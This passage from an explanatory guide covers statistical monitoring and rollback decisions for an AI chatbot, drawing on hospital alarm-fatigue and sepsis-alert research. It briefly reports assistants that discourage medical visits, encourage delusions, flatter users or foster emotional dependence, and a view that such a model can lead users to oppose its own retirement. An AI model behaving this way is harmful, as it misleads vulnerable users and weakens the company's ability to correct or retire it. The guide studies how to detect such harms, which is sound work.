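Publicity can create a signal without any change in the product. If a news story prompts another 60 users of the invented service's new version to report that it once talked them out of seeing a doctor, the PRR jumps from 3.0 to 7.3. All 60 reports may be true, but users of the other versions may have had the same experience just as often and not reported it because the story wasn't about their version. The European Medicines Agency warns of the same effect when unfounded safety concerns get into the news. Sorting complaints by the date of the conversation, rather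 than the date of the complaint, helps to separate a new fault from newly prompted memories. A better check is to grade a random sample of conversations from the new version and the others, since a news story can't change conversations that have already taken place.

Public counts of AI incidents have this weakness too. Williams and Scurrell cite Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. AI use and press interest in AI also grew over those years, so we can't tell from these counts whether the typical conversation became more dangerous. Williams and Scurrell also note that such records overrepresent severe cases, large organizations and wealthy Western countries.

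*Masking* is the opposite error, in which other reports hide a real signal. It can happen in either row of the table. If the new version also suffers an outage that brings in 3,000 complaints, the 40 complaints about the problem fall from 2.0% to 0.8% of its total, and the PRR falls from 3.0 to 1.2. If an older version once had the same fault and drew 300 extra complaints about it, the comparison share rises to 3.9% and the PRR falls to 0.5. In both cases, the new version still has 40 complaints about the problem. Analysts can exclude the outage or the older version and recalculate the ratio, but they must first suspect masking. European regulators have studied whether the large number of reports on COVID-19 vaccines masked signals for other medicines.

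Statistical methods cannot find problems that nobody reports. People complain about what they notice and dislike, so user reports are a good source on refusals and a poor one on flattery. Someone whose delusions the assistant has encouraged may see it as the only one who understands them, and any complaint will come from a relative. A company can make it easier for relatives to complain by offering a reporting form that does not require an account. Reports can also miss problems in automated work. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

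User reports would be slow to reveal a rise in emotional reliance. Suppose one in 1,000 of the invented service's 15,000 reliant users complains, or has a relative who complains, each week, for a total of 15 complaints. If the true number of reliant users rises to 18,000, the company can expect 18 complaints a week. MaxSPRT would typically take three to four months to raise an alarm about that increase, even if the share of people who complain stayed the same.

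## Design alerts that staff can act on, using evidence from hospitals

An alarm helps only if someone believes it and investigates. In 2010 the American press reported the death of a hospital patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that the death was partly due to *alarm fatigue*, in which staff hear so many false or irrelevant alarms that they stop noticing or trusting them.

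### False alarms and useless ones

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored all 2,558,760 monitor alarms from 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal, set off 45% of the alarms they checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' checked alarms were too.

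Many of the true alarms required no action either. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm. Of these, 502 were real, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm each time. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Staff had to find these 12 life-threatening events among the 3,861 alarms.

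The hospital's own settings also increased the number of alarms. The manufacturer had set one rhythm alarm to appear as a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. It sounded 4,361 times that month. Of these alarms, 95% were false, and the rhythm needs no treatment anyway. One patient's heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, so the patient set off more than 15,000 heart-rate alarms in six days. The same patient's persistent irregular rhythm set off another 15,000. An AI company makes the same mistake if it lets a known, unresolved problem raise a new alarm every day.

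Prescribing software has a similar record. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction warnings (92.2%) in 2020. That figure probably overstates how many warnings the doctors ignored, because the two most common reasons, given for 60% of overrides, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. But a doctor in a hurry may pick any reason that closes the window. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to dismiss true alerts too.

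Doctors are more likely to accept an alert that tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts* covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% for patients who had, perhaps because the earlier doses had done no obvious harm.

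### Delays and wider limits

Many alarms end by themselves within seconds, so a monitor can avoid them by waiting before it sounds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used recordings from 3,430 patients on general wards to predict how many low-oxygen alarms each patient would set off per day under different settings:

| Delay before the alarm sounds | Limit at 85% oxygen | Limit at 87% | Limit at 89% |
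|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

With a 20-second delay, lowering the limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of the alarms. Doubling the delay to 40 seconds at the 85% limit then removes 44% of the remaining alarms, so the limit matters more than the delay. But a simulation can't show whether patients would have been harmed during the extra seconds or at the lower oxygen levels.

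Studies in working hospitals rarely answer that question either. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies. In one, nurses adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% and cut alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, alarms became more frequent after nurses tailored the limits to each patient. Few of the nine measured patient outcomes, and most had designs that cannot establish cause. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found no proof that combined programs work better than single measures, and little evidence on whether improvements last.

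Reducing the number of alarms may not reduce alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reports a before-and-after pilot in which a transplant and cardiac unit switched off ten kinds of alert and added a 10-second delay to its oxygen alarms. These changes and standard in-service training were not enough to improve fatigue. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. A Mayo Clinic project, *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, had a more informative design because the team tracked both the alarms per hour and the share of time that infants' oxygen stayed in the target range while they changed alarm limits and delays. An AI company that loosens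 its alert limits can likewise track how many confirmed problems it finds late.

For a daily metric, the equivalent of a delay is a *persistence rule*, which requires several high readings in a row before alerting. Suppose the invented service replaces its upper limit of 2.33% for refusals with a rule that needs two consecutive days above 2.22%. If the days are independent, false alarms about increases fall from an average of one every 741 days to one every 1,976. Both rules take about six days to detect a lasting rise to 2.22%. After a sudden jump to 2.44%, the old rule takes 1.2 days on average and the new one takes 2.1.

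The persistence rule has this advantage only when noise rarely carries over from one day to the next. If each day's rate has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, two high days in a row become about eight times as common, and the rule raises more false alarms than the one-day limit. The team should therefore remove the weekly cycle before it adopts the rule.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, an electronic health records company, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, often without testing it on their own patients.

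Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked its scores for 38,455 past hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The area under the curve is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's cutoff score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall was 33% and its precision was 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to answer 38 alerts to find one such patient.

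In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic said that the cutoff was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do first. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, it said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The point about tuning is fair, but the point about the cutoff addresses only false alerts. A higher cutoff would reduce them, but the model would then miss even more than the 67% of cases it already missed.

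The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset from when doctors intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but objected that this definition trained the model to find sepsis that doctors had already recognized. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* describes later work that supports his objection, in which the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment. Epic (2021) defended its system by citing an independent study in which it led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

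In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it. It beat the first version in all four. With recall held at 60%, its precision ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. But the cutoff needed to reach that recall was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's cutoff could get far too many alerts or hardly any. Google researchers Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, also advise against universal cutoffs for health AI. They want clinicians and developers to set thresholds together according to each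 application's risks.

Precision also depends on how alerts are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied an untuned copy of the new version in three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted once per hospitalization, 14.5% of alerts were correct. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a clinician experiences.

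Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the alerts much worse at identifying sepsis, lowering the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alert often mutes a later one, just when the patient is becoming septic. A team that mutes a noisy metric should therefore still allow a new alert if the metric gets clearly worse.

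### TREWS and the evidence on outcomes

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, over two years in five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 visits, raised 31,591 alerts and had a recall of 82%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 38% isn't directly comparable with Epic's figures, because it reflects clinicians' own judgments. At the request of clinicians, the version at one hospital delayed alerts until there was a second piece of evidence, a sign of organ dysfunction, instead of for a fixed time.

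In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues found that sepsis patients whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those whose alert nobody had confirmed by then. The study compared fast responses with slow ones and had no group without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when a case is clear or a ward is quiet, and either could improve survival. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but could adjust only for factors in the records.

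Other research also suggests that alerts help, but it is not conclusive. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients in departments with alerts had a 19% lower risk of death. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured the effects of using them. One was a randomized trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster treatment alone does not show that more patients survive.

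### Scores that name a responder

A score is easier to act on if staff know in advance who should respond. Britain's Royal College of Physicians built this into NEWS2, the 2017 version of its National Early Warning Score. Staff give 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature) and add 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The total determines the response:

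| Score | Minimum checks | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Ward staff continue routine checks |
| 1 to 4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 in a single measurement | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5 or 6 | Hourly | The nurse calls the medical team at once, and a clinician trained in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
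| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

Under NEWS2, a nurse on a night shift doesn't have to decide whether a score of 7 justifies waking someone. The separate rule for a single measurement prevents five normal readings from hiding one dangerous one. NEWS2 also has a second oxygen scale for patients with certain lung diseases, whose normal oxygen levels would otherwise set off constant alarms. In the invented service, an alarm on refusals should likewise go to a named person, with a deadline for the first look. The service decides separately how to respond to each level of evidence.

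### How many release alarms are real

Like sepsis, harmful releases are uncommon, so even a good rule will raise many false alarms. Let π be the share of releases that are harmful, r the rule's recall and f the share of harmless releases that set it off. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that out of 1,000 releases, 50 are harmful and 950 are not. The table compares a sensitive rule, a strict rule, and the sensitive rule followed by a second check. The second check confirms 90% of the harmful releases it receives and clears 80% of the harmless ones.

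| Rule | Harmful releases caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: 80% recall, 10% false alarms | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Strict: 60% recall, 2% false alarms | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Sensitive, then second check | 36 | 19 | 65% |

Even if the sensitive rule caught all 50 harmful releases, its precision would barely improve, and only 34% of its alarms would be real. The strict rule doubles the precision, but it misses 20 harmful releases instead of 10. The second check catches six more harmful releases than the strict rule, with no more false alarms. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the first alarm came from a grader that misreads the new model's style, running the same grader on more conversations will repeat the error. Human review, or a rerun of the same prompts on the old version, would be a more independent check.

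In practice, a company can only estimate how often its releases are harmful. If 2 of its last 40 releases were harmful, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Over that range, the precision of the sensitive rule rises from 5% to 62%. The company should therefore count how many alarms turn out to be real rather than rely on the calculated precision.

The sensitive rule's 10% false-alarm limit covers all of a release's metrics together. If the invented service checks 20 independent metrics, each can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5%.

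### How many alarms a team can investigate

Answering alarms takes time even when they are false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* puts it at 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. An AI company can decide in advance how much time it has, and set its limits to match:

alarms per week = (reviewers × hours each) / hours per investigation

Suppose the invented service has three analysts who can each spend 30 hours a week on alarms, and a proper investigation takes 12 hours. In that time, an analyst reads flagged conversations, checks the grader against human labels, reruns prompts on the old version and writes up the result. The team can investigate 90/12, or 7.5, alarms a week.

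The team should plan for fewer than 7.5 alarms a week, because alarms don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and average 7.5 a week, the team will receive more than seven in nearly half of all weeks, and a backlog will build up. If they average five, the team will receive more than seven in only about 13% of weeks and can catch up in quieter ones.

The service's 1,000 charts with three-sigma limits would produce about 19 false alarms a week, nearly four times that budget. If the team investigated all of them, it would have less than five hours for each. If one real problem a week is typical, the budget leaves room for four false alarms. To stay within that number, the team could widen the limits to about 3.45 standard deviations or keep three-sigma limits on only about 210 charts. Wider limits would make every chart slower to detect changes, while using fewer charts would leave most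 segments without one.

In some weeks, alerts will exceed any budget the team sets. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* quotes Singh's warning that even well-resourced hospitals can answer only so many alerts. At an AI company, one faulty system prompt could set off alarms on dozens of charts on the same day. The team can treat alarms that start together after the same release as one incident and assign one investigator. Drew and colleagues similarly recommend that monitors sound when a persistent irregular heart rhythm starts and when it ends, but not in between.

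Reviewing individual users is a much larger job. The invented service's grader flags 21,985 people a week as emotionally reliant. Reading their conversations at five minutes per person would take about 1,830 hours, a week's work for 61 full-time reviewers. Reviewing a random sample of 200 people would take 17 hours and give an estimate of the grader's precision to within about 7 percentage points. That is enough to monitor the metric, but it would not help the thousands of reliant users outside the sample.

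### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

A nurse who doubts an alarm can check the patient in seconds. Investigating a rise in refusals from 2.0% to 2.2% takes hours, because the extra refusals may look like ordinary ones and only a comparison across thousands of conversations shows that there are too many. For the same reason, an analyst who reads a few transcripts and finds nothing odd has weak grounds for dismissing the alarm.

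Hospitals have less experience with this kind of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

Nurses also hear alarms every few minutes, whereas the invented team would see about five a week. Nobody has shown that people become desensitized to alarms at that pace. A team could still learn to distrust a rule that is usually wrong, so for AI companies, the precision of alarms probably matters more than their number.

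The largest difference is how many people a missed alarm can harm. An ignored bedside alarm endangers one patient, but a release that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would harm 1,000 of the hypothetical service's weekly users, and all of them would be using the faulty version while the team waited for a second day of data. A delay that suits a bedside monitor can therefore be too long for a model, particularly when the harm is severe and the release has already reached everyone.

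## Choose the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed harm

If a rule's alarms are right 30% of the time, whether an alarm justifies rolling back a new version used by 10 million people depends on how bad a needless rollback would be compared with leaving a harmful version in place.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that the new version is harmful, given everything the team knows. Let C_F be the cost of a needless rollback and C_M the cost of leaving a harmful version in place. A team that rolls back is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. A team that keeps the version has an expected cost of pC_M. Rolling back is therefore better on average when pC_M is greater than (1 − p)C_F, which means

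p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing a harmful version is four times as bad as a needless rollback, the cutoff for rolling back is a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that the alarm is right. If the two are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. An alarm that is right 30% of the time therefore justifies a rollback in the first case but only an investigation in the second. Out of 100 such alarms, 70 are false and 30 are real. Rolling back every time causes 70 needless rollbacks. Never rolling back misses 30 harmful versions, which is as bad as 120 needless rollbacks in the first case and 30 in the second.

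Research on medical decision-making offers the same rule for when to treat a patient who may be ill, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C_M and H with C_F gives the formula above.

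They also warn against double-counting. Suppose a team defines a harmful version as one that has hurt users, and estimates p accordingly. Then p already accounts for the chance that nobody was hurt. If the team also reduces C_M for that reason, it will roll back too rarely.

Sometimes the team already knows that a version is faulty, so p is 1. When a diagnosis is certain, Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the rule is to treat if the risk without treatment exceeds the treatment's harm divided by the share of the risk it removes. If a rollback would remove only half of a fault's harm, because the old version has a milder form of the fault, it is worthwhile only if the fault does more than twice as much harm as the rollback. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it restored a version of GPT-4o that was also somewhat sycophantic.

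### Comparing rules with decision curves

A company also has to choose between alarm rules, often before its managers agree on a cost ratio. *Decision curve analysis*, which medical researchers introduced in 2006, compares rules across a range of ratios. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a cutoff of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The *net benefit* of a test is

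net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and pₜ is the cutoff. At a cutoff of 10%, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 releases, 50 of them harmful. The sensitive rule caught 40 harmful releases and raised 95 false alarms. The strict rule caught 30 and raised 19, while the sensitive rule with a second check caught 36 and also raised 19. Each entry is the number of harmful releases caught minus a deduction for false alarms.

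| Rule | Miss 19 times as bad (5% cutoff) | 9 times (10%) | 4 times (20%) | Equally bad (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 35 | 29 | 16 | −55 |
| Strict | 29 | 28 | 25 | 11 |
| Sensitive, then second check | 35 | 34 | 31 | 17 |
| Roll back every release | 0 | −56 | −188 | −900 |
| Never roll back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a needless rollback is as bad as a missed harm, rolling back on every alarm from the sensitive rule is worse than never rolling back. The rule with a second check is best, or ties for best, in every column. Managers can therefore agree on this rule even if they disagree about whether a missed harm is as bad as one needless rollback or 19. Vickers and colleagues likewise recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences.

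### When to wait for more data

The table leaves out the harm users suffer while the team runs the second check. Whether to wait depends on how much the extra information is worth.

Suppose a needless rollback counts as a loss of 1, keeping a harmful version counts as a loss of 4, and p is 30%. The expected loss is 0.70 if the team rolls back now and 1.20 if it keeps the version. If the team first runs the second check, which confirms 90% of harmful versions and clears 80% of harmless ones, it will roll back a harmless version 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2) and keep a harmful one 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). The expected loss is then 0.14 + 0.03 × 4, or 0.26, which is 0.44 less than rolling back now. Statisticians call this reduction the *expected value of sample information*. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), researchers should stop enrolling patients when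 this value falls below the cost of enrolling more.

The main drawback of collecting more data on a deployed model is the harm done in the meantime. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the *expected cost of delayed action* as the value lost by taking the best action later instead of now. Suppose C_M builds up evenly over the four weeks until the next version is due, so that each day a harmful version does one-seventh as much damage as a needless rollback. The delay matters only when the version is harmful and the check will confirm it, which happens 27% of the time. Each day of waiting therefore adds an expected loss of about 0.04. A two-day check is easily worth the delay, but one that took more than 11 days would not be.

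If the harm were graver, so that leaving a harmful version in place was 40 times as bad as a needless rollback, the team should roll back any version with more than a 2.4% chance of being harmful. A version that passed the check would still have a 5% chance, so the team would roll it back whatever the result. It should therefore skip the check and roll back immediately.

Information is worth more when a company can reuse it. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) estimates that uncertainty about an ovarian cancer model's performance could mean up to three fewer net true positives per 1,000 decisions, or up to 30 fewer a year where doctors make 10,000 such decisions annually. Similarly, a study of a grader's errors is worth more to a company than its value for the current release decision, because it can also improve every later one.

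Daily monitoring poses the choice between acting and waiting again every day. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for one version of this problem. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, the aim is to minimize

P(T < ν) + λE[(T − ν)⁺]

where ν is the day of the change, T is the day of the alarm, and λ is the cost of a day's delay relative to a false alarm. The first term is the chance of a false alarm and the second is the average delay multiplied by its cost. If a change that has not yet happened is equally likely to begin on any given day, the best rule is to update the probability of a change daily and raise the alarm when it passes a fixed cutoff. A cutoff of 95% keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

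### Alarm limits chosen by cost

Costs can also determine the limits on a control chart. A false alarm on the chart leads only to an investigation, so it costs far less than a needless rollback. In 1956 Acheson Duncan published a method for choosing a Shewhart chart's settings to minimize long-run cost, including the costs of false alarms, production during an undetected fault, sampling and repairs. This approach is called *economic design*.

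Suppose the invented service develops a fault every 200 days on average, and each fault raises the refusal rate from 2.0% to 2.22%. The table shows the total burden per fault from false alarms and delayed detection, measured in investigations, under three assumptions about how much harm a fault does each day it goes undetected.

| Upper limit | False alarms per fault | Days to detect fault | Cost if a day equals ¼ investigation | 1 investigation | 5 investigations |
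|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22% (2σ) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | **14.6** |
| 2.28% (2.5σ) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | **4.5** | 17.4 |
| 2.33% (3σ) | 0.3 | 6.3 | **1.8** | 6.6 | 31.8 |
| 2.39% (3.5σ) | 0.05 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 74.9 |

The usual three-sigma limit is the best of the four only if a day with an undetected fault matters much less than an investigation. If such a day matters five times as much as an investigation, the team should accept about 15 times as many false alarms to find the fault four days sooner.

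This simple calculation does not carry over to CUSUM and EWMA charts. Many studies have designed these charts using Lorenzen and Vance's 1986 cost formula, which they presented as valid for any chart. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, compared the formula with simulations of EWMA charts and found errors of up to 20%. The formula treats the chart as restarting when the fault occurs, but CUSUM and EWMA charts carry over values from earlier days. They derived a corrected formula but found it impractical to compute, and suggest simulating the costs instead. In their tests, 10,000 simulated cycles gave accurate estimates.

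The cheapest design can also produce more false alarms than staff can handle. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) avoid this in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* by minimizing both cost and detection delay while requiring a minimum average run length between false alarms. An AI company would set that minimum based on how many alarms its analysts can investigate.

### What a needless rollback costs

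Even a rollback to a version users already know can harm them, because they lose whatever the new version does better, including any safety fixes. For example, a needless return from OpenAI's October 2025 model to its August one would have undone a large improvement in replies on emotional reliance. Any rollback also disrupts the work of people who have adapted to the new version and can distress those who have become attached to it.

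The best evidence on distress comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see inappropriate sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay worldwide, and companions that had taken part in it now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February. The share of posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, or from 4 posts to 63. Mentions of refunds rose from 0.10% to 3.30%. In late March the company let people who had signed up before February restore their original companions.

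These figures do not measure how many users became unwell. People in distress may have been more likely to post, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish cause. They therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Among those who imagined that their companion had turned cold, average mourning on a 100-point scale was 50.6 without the option to go back to the original and 39.0 with it. The option reduced the distress but left it well above the 8.5 reported by people who imagined no change and had no such option. In another experiment, people reported slightly more mourning even when they imagined that their companion had only become better at understanding language than when they imagined it stayed the same (21.4 compared with 13.9). Both experiments measured reactions to an imagined loss, which may differ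 from reactions to a real one.

OpenAI met similar resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it restored GPT-4o within days as an option for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, 27% described emotional attachment, and 6% described both. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

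Lai also found that the way OpenAI made the change may have increased the anger. Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the rest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what some users lost but not how common such losses were.

The dispute continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people objected to how the model was managed as well as to its removal. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI confirmed that it could switch a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, and the company had used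 their feedback to improve the personality and creative abilities of later models. In the invented service, 0.1% of the 10 million weekly users would be 10,000 people, and losing the model would barely change the average satisfaction score, however strongly those people felt about it.

Both cases involved changes to something people had used for a long time. Few people will have grown attached to a version that the company withdraws after four days, so a rollback should cause little distress soon after launch and more as time passes. The same evidence can also favor a rollback, because if the new version is the one that seems cold, leaving it in place prolongs the distress.

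Counting users' distress in C_F creates another difficulty, because the model that fosters the most dependence will be the most painful to remove. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, since a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A team can still count this distress, but it should compare it with the harm of leaving the model in place for months. Letting users keep the version they prefer lowers C_F but leaves the most attached users with the model that may be harming them.

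### Can these costs go on one scale?

A critic may object that nobody can say how many hours of disrupted work are as bad as one person's dependence on a chatbot, let alone a suicide. A rollback also often harms different people from those it protects. Any exact value for C_F or C_M would be largely invented, and the formula could make it look scientific.

The objection is a valid criticism of exact values, but a team can use the rule without them. It can calculate the break-even ratio and judge whether the actual ratio is higher or lower. At p = 30%, a rollback is justified if a missed harmful version is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless rollback. Managers who put the ratio between 5 and 50 would all roll back.

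The team can also state the tradeoff as the number of people disrupted for each case of harm prevented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new version of the invented service has raised the number of emotionally reliant users by 3,000. A rollback would reverse that rise but disrupt the work of 20,000 people. It would prevent 900 cases on average, so it would disrupt about 22 people for each case prevented. A critic can judge whether that ratio is acceptable without assigning a value to either harm.

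A company that doesn't state how much worse a missed harmful version is than a needless rollback still makes that judgment implicitly through its decisions. If it never rolls back on alarms that are right 30% of the time, it is acting as if a missed harmful version were at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless rollback.

A range is most useful when it is narrow enough to rule out some choices. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging a test's performance over only the relevant cutoffs, such as 5% to 20%, instead of every possible one. Even a reasonable range will sometimes include the break-even point, and a manager then has to make a judgment and explain it. The value of p may be as uncertain as the weights given to false alarms and missed harm. With 2 harmful releases among the last 40, the estimate of p for an alarm from the sensitive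 rule could be anywhere from 5% to 62%, which includes both the 20% and the 50% cutoffs.

### Harm margins

Some harms are serious enough that a company may want a fixed limit on how much they can worsen, whatever the benefits elsewhere. This limit, called a *harm margin*, is the largest worsening the company has declared tolerable in advance. Before approving a version, the company asks for evidence that any worsening is smaller than the margin.

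A *non-inferiority test* can provide that evidence. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the version passes only if the data disprove this, so a version with too little data fails. An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed. A small sample will often fail to disprove that even when the change is large, so a version can pass by default.

Drug regulators use such tests to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie on the acceptable side of the margin. Researchers must justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and no single rule for choosing it covers every case. The agency consulted until May 2026 on a draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority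 and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025).

Suppose the invented service sets a margin of 0.2 percentage points for refusals of harmless requests, and the new version's rate is 0.05 points higher than the holdback group's. After one day, with 50,000 graded responses per group, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.22, so the version has not yet passed. If the difference is the same after a week, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.02 to a rise of 0.12, and the version passes. The difference is not statistically significant on either date, but only the week of data rules out a rise of 0.2 points. (These intervals allow only for sampling error.)

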